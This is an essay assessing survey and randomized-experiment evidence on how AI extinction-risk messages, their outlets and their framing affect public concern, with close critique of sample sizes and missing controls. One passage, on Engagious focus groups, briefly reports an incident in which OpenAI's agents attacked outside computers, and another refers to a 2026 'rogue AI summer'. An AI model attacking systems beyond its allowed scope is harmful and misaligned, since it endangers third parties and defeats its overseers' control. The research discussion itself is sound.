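The Observatory also asked people whether they trusted the outlet whose item they had seen. It then reasoned roughly as follows:

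1. More than 80 percent of participants had some trust in The Economist, CNBC, CNN and Time, compared with 55 percent in the group that read the Fox article and 62 percent in the group that watched the Fox clip.
2. The Fox items moved people least.
3. So AI warnings have more effect when they come from a trusted channel.

The gap in trust is too large to be due to chance, but what people meant by trust is less clear. The Observatory's figures for Fox and The Economist are much higher than YouGov's, probably because the Observatory counted anyone who reported "some level of trust". That could include viewers who had serious doubts about Fox but trusted it a little.

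The second premise is true of awareness, concern and likelihood of voting, but not of the extinction estimate. The Fox clip raised the mean estimate by about 8 points, as much as The Economist's video did, and the Fox article tied for last with the article that Barten and Roman Yampolskiy wrote for Time.

Even on awareness, the difference between any two items is uncertain. In a group of 50, 48 percent is 24 people and 30 percent is 15. The standard error of the difference between the two groups is:

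> √(0.48 × 0.52/50 + 0.30 × 0.70/50) ≈ 0.096

The 95 percent interval for the 18-point gap runs from about −1 to 37 points, so CNN's clip could have been more than twice as effective as a Fox item or no better. The Observatory would have needed about 110 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap of 18 points.

Together, The Economist, CNN, CNBC and Yudkowsky's article raised awareness in 98 of 200 people (49 percent), while the two Fox items raised it in about 30 of 100. The gap is 19 points, with an interval from about 8 to 30. If Barten and Yampolskiy's article were added to the non-Fox items and had done no better than Fox, the interval would still run from about 4 to 26 points. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for Fox's poor result on awareness, if the groups were otherwise alike.

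But a narrower interval does not show why the Fox items did worse. The pooled groups differ in speaker, argument and format as well as outlet, so a hundred thousand more participants would measure the combined effect of all those differences very precisely. The comparison would also still be between five items and two, and Fox might have done much better if the Observatory had chosen two other Fox items.

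### How much could trust explain?

It is possible to work out how strong the effect of trust would have to be to produce the gap by itself. Suppose that 85 percent of people in the four pooled groups trusted the outlet, and that someone who distrusted it was half as likely to become more aware as someone who trusted it. If *a* is the chance for a trusting viewer, then:

> 0.85*a* + 0.15 × *a*/2 = 0.49, so *a* ≈ 0.53

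An average of 58.5 percent trusted Fox in its two groups. With the same chances, awareness there should have risen in:

> 0.585 × 0.53 + 0.415 × 0.265 ≈ 0.42

The expected figure for Fox is therefore 42 percent of participants, but the actual figure was about 30. On these assumptions, trust accounts for 7 of the 19 points and something else for the other 12. If distrust had completely stopped people from becoming more aware, the expected figure would be 34 percent, which is much closer to the actual one.

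Distrust is unlikely to have had that strong an effect. In the Yale study, distrusted sources still had more than a quarter of the effect of trusted ones, and the same ratio would put Fox at 39 percent. Fox's observed figure was 30 percent, give or take about 9 points, which doesn't rule out trust as the whole explanation, but its effect would have to be unusually strong.

The Observatory could have examined this more directly because it had each person's answers about both trust and AI. It could have compared people in the Fox groups who trusted Fox with people in the same groups who did not, since both would have seen the same words delivered by the same people. The comparison would be rough, with about 58 people on one side and 42 on the other, and the two sides would still differ in politics. But it would be much more relevant to the claim than comparing Fox's audience with The Economist's.

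After the Fox clip, the mean estimate rose a good deal but the median barely moved, so a few people must have given much higher figures. In a group of 50, two people who go from 10 percent to 90 percent raise the mean by 3.2 points. The Observatory suggested that the people who gave much higher figures might be those who trusted Fox, but they might equally have been people who found Doocy's question frightening or who answered carelessly.

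The medians don't fit the argument about trust. More than 80 percent of people trusted CNN and Time, but CNN's group and the readers of Barten and Yampolskiy's Time article had some of the smallest changes in the median, along with both Fox groups.

The Observatory also acknowledged that the well-known people or professors in the CNN, CNBC and Time items might have helped. That explanation has exceptions too, since Fox's article was about Hinton, one of the most eminent scientists in the field, and The Economist's video ranked first on awareness with a member of the magazine's staff as presenter.

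### Two items from the same outlet

Yudkowsky's article in Time raised the mean extinction estimate by 11 points, while Barten and Yampolskiy's, also in Time, raised it by about 4. Readers' general trust in the magazine is unlikely to explain the difference, since it published both. The two Fox items also differed in effect, with the clip raising the estimate by about 8 points and the article by about 4.

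The five items from the more trusted outlets raised the estimate by an average of about 8 points, and the two Fox items raised it by an average of about 6. That difference of about 2 points is smaller than the difference between the two Time articles or between the two Fox items, so on this measure the choice of item mattered more than the choice of outlet.

These contrasts are also uncertain. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 15 points, the interval around the 7-point gap for Time would run from about 1 to 13, and the interval around the 4-point gap for Fox would include zero. People in this kind of survey often give round numbers and change them by large amounts, so the intervals could easily be wider.

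The wording of the items explains the estimates better than trust does. Yudkowsky's article and the Doocy clip, which both contained the prediction that everyone would die, raised the estimate by 11 and 8 points. The more cautious warnings from Hinton and from Barten and Yampolskiy each raised it by about 4 points. People may give a higher estimate after hearing a confident prediction, even if they were given no reason for it. However, Russell's CNN interview raised the estimate by 9 points without any prediction that everyone would die, and five items are too few to establish a pattern.

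The Observatory's case looks strongest on concern. Both Time articles raised concern by 1.3 points, and the two Fox items raised it by 0.7 and 0.9. The effect varied little within each outlet but clearly between them, as we would expect if the outlet's name mattered. But the two Fox items were also the only ones, among those whose content is known, that did not explain why an AI's aims might differ from ours. Viewers might have been less concerned because they had not heard how the danger would arise.

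The Observatory also tested one CNN clip in each round. The first clip did considerably better on awareness than the later one, the interview with Russell. The Observatory noted that the first clip scored far above what trust in CNN would predict. An article in The Washington Post scored far below the level predicted for that newspaper.

The CNN clip, *Hawking: A.I. could be end of human race*, did very well in the first round. Geoffrey Miller, who had read the results, suggested that it benefited from Hawking's reputation as a genius whom people did not associate with either party. Jakub Kraus, another reader, pointed out that Hawking was hardly in the clip. From 1:20 until its end at 5:51, it was an interview with James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker and author. CNBC's article was mostly about Hawking, but its effects were unremarkable.

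Kraus guessed that the clip might have worked because Barrat was an excellent speaker. The comparison with CNBC does not separate the effect of Hawking's reputation from that of video versus text. But Kraus was right that a clip's title is poor evidence of who persuaded viewers. More than three-quarters of the clip went to Barrat, whom the title did not mention, so a researcher who coded it as "eminent scientist on a trusted network" would have misidentified the main speaker.

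### Videos, articles and length

In the first round, videos had a larger effect than articles by an average of 4.8 points, which the Observatory reported as statistically significant. However, all three Dutch items were articles, so part of the gap may come from differences between Dutch and American participants. The videos also featured Musk and PewDiePie, who are much more famous than most people quoted in a newspaper.

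This result is weak evidence against the argument about trust. Participants in the first round generally considered mainstream media more trustworthy than YouTube channels, yet the videos, which included PewDiePie's, did better as a group than the articles. The evidence is weak because the strong CNN clip may account for much of the videos' advantage.

The second round provides little evidence that videos in general have more effect than articles. The four videos raised the mean extinction estimate by about 8.5 points on average and the three articles by about 6, but the largest rise followed Yudkowsky's article. Concern rose by almost the same amount on average, about 1.3 points after videos and 1.2 after articles.

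Combining both rounds, the Observatory found that longer articles tended to raise awareness in more people, though the relation was weaker for videos. A longer article has more room to explain how a harmless goal could lead to disaster, and it keeps the reader thinking about AI for longer before the second set of questions. But length was not the only factor, since Salon's article raised awareness in many more people than The Washington Post's, which had a similar word count.

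Short articles can also have an effect. In a pilot study, Noah Wilson gave people a three-minute explainer about superintelligence. Afterwards, 52 percent were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 56 percent were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. Wilson used a different measure from the Observatory's, so these results can't be used to rank his article against its items. They do suggest that an explanation of the risk doesn't have to be as long as a magazine essay.

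### Who answered, and who asked

Peter Wildeford, another reader, asked the Observatory whether 300 people were enough. The Observatory had used that number in its account of the pause results, although seven groups of 50 make 350. It replied that the answer depended on the size of the change. It argued that a small sample can detect a rise in awareness from 5 to 50 percent, but that detecting a difference of 1 percent would require a much larger one.

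That answers whether the surveys show a change at all. If 24 out of 50 people put AI higher on their lists after a clip, the interval runs from about 34 to 62 percent, well above zero. The reply does not answer whether one outlet did better than another, where the differences are far smaller than 45 points. It also leaves out the missing control group, a problem no sample size can solve. Without people who saw an unrelated item, the Observatory cannot tell how much of the rise came from the argument about AI and how much came from asking people the same questions twice with an obvious hint in between.

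This problem affects the comparisons between outlets less, because every group answered twice. But the Observatory described seven separate surveys and did not mention assigning people to them at random. If one survey attracted more people who already followed AI news, or ran on a day when AI was in the headlines, its item could seem more or less effective than it was.

Wildeford also warned that Prolific's participants were quite liberal and educated. He said 74 percent of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. He recommended correcting for this by giving more weight to responses from underrepresented groups.

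The politics of the sample matter more than usual in a study of news channels because Democrats trust CNN and distrust Fox. In a mostly Democratic group, the more trusted outlets are therefore also the ones that match people's politics. Running the same surveys with Republicans, who would probably have trusted Fox more than CNN, would have been a useful test. If the Fox items had then moved people most, trust would look like a good explanation. If they had still moved people least, the items' content would be the likelier cause.

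Another concern is that Barten directs the Observatory, co-wrote one of the two Time articles it tested, and presented the results. His 2023 posts, under the username otto.barten, include the Time article in March, both reports on the second round in May, and another Time piece, *An AI Pause Is Humanity's Best Bet For Preventing Extinction*, in July. He was therefore measuring support for a pause shortly before publicly arguing for one.

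There is no sign that he favoured his own article. The Observatory reported that it had one of the two smallest effects on the extinction estimate. But the conflict of interest is broader, because an organisation that exists to raise awareness through the media has an interest in finding that this works. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* has a similar problem. It also surveyed the same people before and after, in this case at a discussion of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Nate Soares co-wrote both the book and the survey report. The easiest safeguard in each case would be for someone with no stake in the result to repeat the study.

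The Observatory asked for more data on both length and trust, warned that it had measured only short-term effects, and acknowledged that it had not investigated why trusted sources might work better. It still concluded that items from outlets such as The Economist and CNN "have a greater impact on the public" than those from Fox, but seven items are too few to support that conclusion.

### Awareness since 2022

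The answers that people gave before seeing any item also show how many already thought of AI as a possible cause of extinction. In the first round, 6.9 percent of Americans named it, and in the second, 12.3 percent. The Observatory called this "a growth of 178 percent", but the second figure is 178 percent of the first. The growth is 78 percent:

> (12.3 − 6.9)/6.9 ≈ 0.78

Awareness rose by 5.4 percentage points, from 24 to 43 people out of 350. The interval around that estimate runs from about 1 to 10 points, so the increase was probably real but could have been quite small.

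The Observatory has repeated the question since then with about 300 Americans each time. It found 15 percent in April 2024, 24 percent in December 2025 and 34 percent by the summer of 2026. The most recent rise, of 10 points, has an uncertainty interval of about 3 to 17 points. Barten did not think the 34 percent was very meaningful in itself, because the method was rough and some people gave inconsistent answers, but he was confident that awareness had risen.

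Readers of the December survey objected that someone might know the argument about AI well and still think three other dangers more likely. Barten doubted that this made much difference, because he thought few people seriously worried about three other causes of extinction. A larger survey suggests that it may matter more than he thought. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, put nearly the same question to 1,452 British adults in the summer of 2024. In the results, weighted to match the population, 58 percent named climate change, 42 percent nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, 37 percent pandemics and 9 percent AI. About nine in ten participants named exactly three causes, so naming AI usually meant leaving out another cause.

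Limiting how many causes respondents can name can distort comparisons between political groups. Voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, seemed the most likely to mention AI, but Rethink Priorities thought this might only be because they mentioned climate change less and so had an answer left for AI. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found the same pattern in the United States. When asked to pick up to three likely causes of extinction, 18 percent of Republicans and 12 percent of Democrats picked AI, while 12 percent of Republicans and 56 percent of Democrats picked climate change.

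YouGov's overall figure was 16 percent in August 2025, lower than the 24 percent the Observatory found four months later, even though only YouGov showed people a list that included "Robots / artificial intelligence". In Britain, a list seemed to raise the figure for AI, since 17 percent chose it from one in 2023 and 9 percent named it unaided in 2024. Awareness may have grown during the autumn of 2025, but people on Prolific also probably think about AI more than the public does.

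The growth could also look steeper than it was nationally if Prolific's users are mostly liberal. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent.

Asking directly about the danger gives much higher figures. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 73 percent of Americans were concerned about a possible threat from AI to human survival. This is consistent with the 34 percent, because people can be concerned about a threat when a pollster raises it but not think of it unprompted. Brian O'Neill, a dean at Quinnipiac, added that people were much more worried about humans using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening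 humans.

The Observatory's surveys cannot show whether any of the five news outlets contributed to the rise in awareness. Each survey questioned different people, so the Observatory cannot link a change in anyone's answer to what they had watched or read. Barten suggested that the latest increase was caused by faster progress in AI and by the "rogue AI summer" of 2026, with the media attention it received. The Observatory had earlier pointed to coverage of ChatGPT, which at least 80 percent of participants in every group already knew about in April 2023. People could also have learned about the risk from friends, films or social media, or formed an opinion by using a chatbot.

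A survey that asked about news habits could show whether awareness had grown faster among CNN's viewers than among Fox's, but on its own it couldn't show that the coverage caused the difference. People who choose CNN differ from people who choose Fox in politics, age and other ways, and according to YouGov, liberals have become more worried while conservatives have not. CNN's audience would probably show the larger rise even if the network had never mentioned extinction.

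## What randomized experiments show about existential-risk messages

People in the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys became more worried after seeing an item about AI, but without a control group, the surveys couldn't show how much of the change came from the item. Researchers can measure this by randomly assigning people to read a warning or to read either nothing or something unrelated, then asking both groups the same questions. With enough people, the groups will be similar in politics, education and existing fears. In an invented example, the mean estimate of extinction risk rises from 14 to 22 percent among people who read a warning and from 14 to 18 percent among people who did not. The increase among readers is 8 percentage points, but 4 of those points also appear in the group that read no warning, so the estimated effect of the warning is 4 points.

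In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?*, Grace and Young (2024) informally polled about 570 Americans. They asked how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or leave people substantially disempowered, showed each person one of eleven arguments, and asked again. One argument was a dummy that was only about AI contributing to music production, though they introduced it, like the others, as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity. People rated it more compelling than eight of the ten real arguments, and it did better than two of them at raising estimates.

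In the main poll of 500 people, the real arguments raised the average estimate by about 1.3 points, far less than the 4 to 11 points in the Observatory's second round. About 20 percent of people raised their estimate, but 15 percent lowered it. Some of this movement was noise, since people using a slider can't easily select the same number twice.

### What extinction headlines changed

Two political scientists at the University of Zurich ran three much larger experiments between February and June 2024. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, randomly assigned 10,800 people to groups across the three. They preregistered their hypotheses, filing them in advance so that they could not choose afterwards which ones to test. They recruited through Prolific, as the Observatory had, but balanced their samples for ideology and gender.

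One group read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a catastrophic risk. Another group read five about present harms such as bias, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of The New York Times so that differences in writing style would not affect the results.

People then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, or how much impact they would have. The table compares people who read the catastrophe headlines with the control group. The *p*-value is roughly the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they tested 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and without an adjustment three or four would probably look significant by chance.

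| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
| Capability, existential risks | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability, present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| Capability, present harms | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
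| Capability, present harms | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact, present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, present harms | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood, present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, present harms | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The catastrophe headlines led people to rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The effect is small but fairly solid, because it appeared in both experiments that used that scale. Its meaning is less clear. The question asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" a problem, and someone can believe that AI could end humanity without believing that it will. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this ambiguity after the February experiment and added separate questions about likelihood and impact.

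Participants rated existential risks below present harms on both capability and likelihood, even when they had just read about catastrophe. They rated the two about the same on impact, which is odd because one would expect the end of humanity to have a greater impact than biased software. Perhaps they imagined something milder than extinction or did not take the question literally.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

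Critics have long argued that extinction warnings draw attention away from the harm AI already does, a claim Hoes and Gilardi call the distraction hypothesis. If it is correct, people who have read about catastrophe will rate present harms as less serious than the control group does.

Six of the seven differences for present harms in the table are increases, though only one of the six is statistically significant after adjustment. Reading about one danger of AI may make people slightly more suspicious of the technology in general. The exception is a drop of 0.42 in the perceived impact of present harms in the May experiment, which just missed significance. Critics would expect such a drop if bias and job losses look minor beside extinction. But the June experiment, with 4,800 people, did not reproduce it. Its 95 percent interval runs from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop as large as May's is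 unlikely.

The article's title is therefore a little stronger than its results, which Hoes and Gilardi describe as mixed. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said only that talking about long-term dangers does not necessarily make people less alert to current ones.

Ratings also test only part of the critics' concern, because readers can worry more about every risk at once, while legislators and editors have to choose which risks to prioritize. Asking people to rank the risks would better reflect that choice. Hoes and Gilardi included rankings in their first two experiments, but their article concentrates on the ratings. The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make ordinary readers indifferent to bias or misinformation, but they don't test whether years of extinction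 warnings have affected laws or research budgets.

### Fear, hope and credibility

Johanna, an Oxford master's student who described her dissertation on the Effective Altruism Forum, ran an experiment on 1,200 Americans using whole articles that differed in tone. A control group read none of them. Everyone else read that powerful AI could cause a catastrophe, either because people misused it or because it got out of control. One version covered only the dangers, another stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and a mixed version began with fear and ended with hope.

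The frightening article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed one and the hopeful one. Of the frightening article's readers, 9 percent gave existential risk the highest rating on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2 percent of the control group. If the groups were equal in size, that is about 27 people compared with 6. The frightening article also increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most.

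All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the three were not significant. An automatic summary on the forum nevertheless reported that a more hopeful appeal creates more support for regulation.

Because readers were randomly assigned to articles, the articles very probably caused these differences from the control group. Johanna's explanations for the differences are less certain because they rest on correlations between readers' answers. Readers who said they felt more fear or found the article more credible tended to see a greater risk, and those who thought regulation would work tended to support it.

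Participants were not randomly assigned to feel afraid, though. Someone already worried about AI would probably find the article more frightening and credible, and rate the risk higher, even if neither reaction affected the rating. Similarly, people who generally like regulation may say that it works because they like it. To test whether believing that regulation works increases support for it, a researcher could give everyone the same article and give a random half an extra paragraph on how safety rules have worked in aviation.

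Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory commented that, with only one article for each emotion, some other property of the article could explain its effect. Johanna herself asked readers to be cautious because it was her first study of this kind and she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

Readers in Johanna's experiment found the frightening article less credible than the others, which seems to have limited its effect. If so, a trusted source might help an alarming message more than a mild one. Johanna did not test this, because she varied the article but not its source.

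### Do nearer harms move people to act?

A message can raise someone's estimate of a risk without getting them to act on it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that extinction messages fail to get people to act and that campaigners should start with harms to jobs and children. They are not sceptical about the danger of extinction, and they hope that public anger over nearer harms will lead to safety testing, independent audits and liability rules, which could also reduce the risk of catastrophe.

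They give three psychological reasons: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage more easily with things they can relate to their own lives. They also cite Google searches for "AI extinction", which stayed very low even after the pause letter and the extinction statement. In August 2025, after news coverage of a 16-year-old's suicide, searches about AI and suicide rose sharply, and searches for AI regulation rose with them.

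Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these psychological effects apply to AI. The randomized experiments don't fit well with the idea that people dismiss talk of extinction to protect themselves. The frightening article raised perception of the risk among Johanna's readers more than the hopeful article did, but it should have left them unmoved if they were dismissing the threat. It also made them slightly more likely to say they would read or talk about the subject.

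Their own evidence on action comes from an October 2025 test of 18 messages, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly selected messages and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall, though they ranked fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

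This method ranks messages well because people can't call all of them compelling. But it only compares the messages with each other, so it can't show whether all 18 would get people to protest or none would. The test also relied on people's own predictions of what would make them act, which can differ greatly from what they do.

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2024 experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. About a quarter, chosen at random, read a statement by an invented politician about AI and automation destroying jobs. Others read an optimistic statement, a balanced one, or none.

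The statement about lost jobs increased the share of participants who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points. It had no significant effect on willingness to sign a petition, while the optimistic and balanced statements reduced that willingness by about 3 points. Across the sample, almost 43 percent said they would sign a petition on Change.org, but only about 3 percent did. In a follow-up survey of 2,991 participants about two months later, the statements no longer had a detectable effect on which policies people wanted.

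Battiston and colleagues tested messages about jobs, the theme that Trippenbach and colleagues recommend most, and found that they changed opinions for a while but did not move people to act. Trippenbach and colleagues saw a hint of this in their own focus groups, where people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics. Battiston and colleagues did not test an extinction message, so their study can't show which kind works better.

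Opinion has also shifted since they wrote. Blue Rose Research (2026), a polling firm, found that AI still ranked only 29th of 39 issues in importance to Americans that January, although it had risen more than any other issue over the previous year. By mid-September, after a series of warnings from people in the industry, about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, took what was apparently the same poll as a sign that people believed the warnings. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reported that over 90 percent considered guardrails for AI important.

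These figures make it harder to argue that the public can't take extinction seriously. They are weaker evidence that people will mobilize, because agreeing with a pollster takes little effort. People also still worried about nearer harms. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that people were concerned about jobs and wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reported on a Chapman University survey in which Americans were more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of climate change.

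Answers also depend on the question. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), a critique by a technology-policy think tank, pointed out that 69 percent of people in a Blue Rose survey thought superintelligent AI would be mostly harmful, but 44 percent were optimistic about AI's future and 41 percent were pessimistic.

Trippenbach and colleagues had to explain an apparent counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which affected opinion and policy on nuclear weapons by showing a nuclear war. They reasoned that viewers knew the pictures of Hiroshima, and that millions remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. By the same reasoning, a warning about AI might work better once people had a real event to connect it with.

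*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, contains an unplanned comparison of two ways to support claims about AI catastrophe. Focus group participants registered their reactions while they listened to a script. In July 2026, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computers. Most participants had not heard of it, many were horrified, and the idea of a catastrophe seemed much more plausible to them.

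The August script also began with jobs, harm to children and other present problems, as Trippenbach and colleagues would advise. It then raised the possibility of AI threatening humans on its own, so a message can start with nearer harms and still include the larger one. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the groups were small, participants were not randomly assigned, and Engagious changed other parts of the script between July and August.

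### An hour's argument at Harvard

All these messages were short, whereas *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* covers people who listened for an hour. In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk of about 13 minutes at Harvard, arguing that advanced AI threatens human extinction. Greg Kestin, a physicist there, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

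About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed matching surveys before and after. Their mean estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction, or similarly severe disempowerment, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Most people did not change their answer, but 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 73 to 85 percent.

Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates the most. Nine of the 15 people who had known a little about it raised their estimates, and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. This may be evidence that the argument persuades people who haven't heard it before. However, the survey asked about prior knowledge only after the event, and someone who found the talk eye-opening might conclude that they had known little, which would produce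 some of the same pattern.

The study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the argument from the pressure to agree with a speaker one has just heard. Another 40 people answered the survey before the talk but not the one after it, and if unconvinced listeners were more likely to leave early, the average rise is too high. Trippenbach and colleagues singled out the title of Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as the kind of message most people would reject. The study can't test that claim because its audience chose to attend.

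The study suggests that interested people can hear objections to the extinction argument and still become more worried. Grace and Young saw the opposite in their first small poll, where they printed counterarguments beneath each argument. Of the people who changed their estimates, 21 lowered them and 7 raised them. When Grace and Young removed the counterarguments in later polls, estimates rose overall. The results may differ because Soares could answer each objection at Harvard, whereas the poll included no replies to the counterarguments. The difference could also come from the audience.

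A lottery for seats would give a much better test. If more people wanted to attend than the room could hold, the organisers could admit half of them at random and survey everyone a month later. The results would still apply only to people who wanted to come, but they would show whether the evening had changed their minds and whether the change lasted.

### Changing the messenger

No published experiment appears to have shown people the same extinction warning under the names of different news outlets, and none from 2025 or 2026 appears to have attributed the same warning to a scientist, an executive, a politician and a religious leader. The closest experiment is about AI and the environment.

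In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), 2,142 Americans read either nothing or a short text on how AI helps or harms the environment. The researchers attributed each text to a scientist for some readers and to a news source for others, so they could measure the effect of the message separately from the effect of its source.

On a scale from −100 to 100, the negative text lowered people's view of AI's environmental impact by 28.4 points when it came from a scientist and by 30.4 when it came from the news. The positive text raised it by about 20 points whichever source it came from. The source made a significant difference to only one of many outcomes, how much people wanted an AI-enabled fridge.

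This is some evidence that what people hear about AI matters far more than who tells them. But the news version reported scientists' findings, so participants may have trusted it because of the scientists. The experiment also did not compare news outlets, such as CNN and Fox News, with each other. And few people doubt claims about electricity use as much as they doubt a prediction that everyone will die.

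Other studies change the messenger and the message together. Field randomly assigned AI experts to read one of four texts, including one by Stuart Russell and one from WIRED that did not mention existential risk. If Russell's text was more persuasive, either his reputation or his argument could explain it. The Engagious groups have a similar limitation because the firm replaced the executives with an incident rather than another speaker.

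Telling people that experts are worried may do little to raise their estimates of extinction risk. Of Grace and Young's eleven arguments, the one from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates. One reader suggested this was because it included experts' estimate of about a 5 percent chance of extinction. The average person in the polls started at 24 percent, so the experts' estimate may have been reassuring.

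In a pilot study, Wilson randomly assigned 100 people to read one of four texts, including one about experts' concerns. The differences between the texts' effects were not significant. He reported a medium effect on concern, but the statistic he used measures how much the four groups differed from one another. It can't show how much reading any of the texts increased concern, and he had no control group to compare them with.

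By contrast, *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which telling people that scientists agreed did increase support for beneficial uses of AI. Agreement among scientists may be more persuasive when the news is good, or when the scientists aren't warning about their own field. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (2025) found that Americans view AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they think AI research has unintended consequences. Someone with that view could trust an AI scientist less, or take a warning from one as an admission. The same study found that political ideology and media habits predicted opinions of AI science much less well than opinions of climate science, which is some reason to expect a smaller partisan split over who delivers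 a warning about AI.
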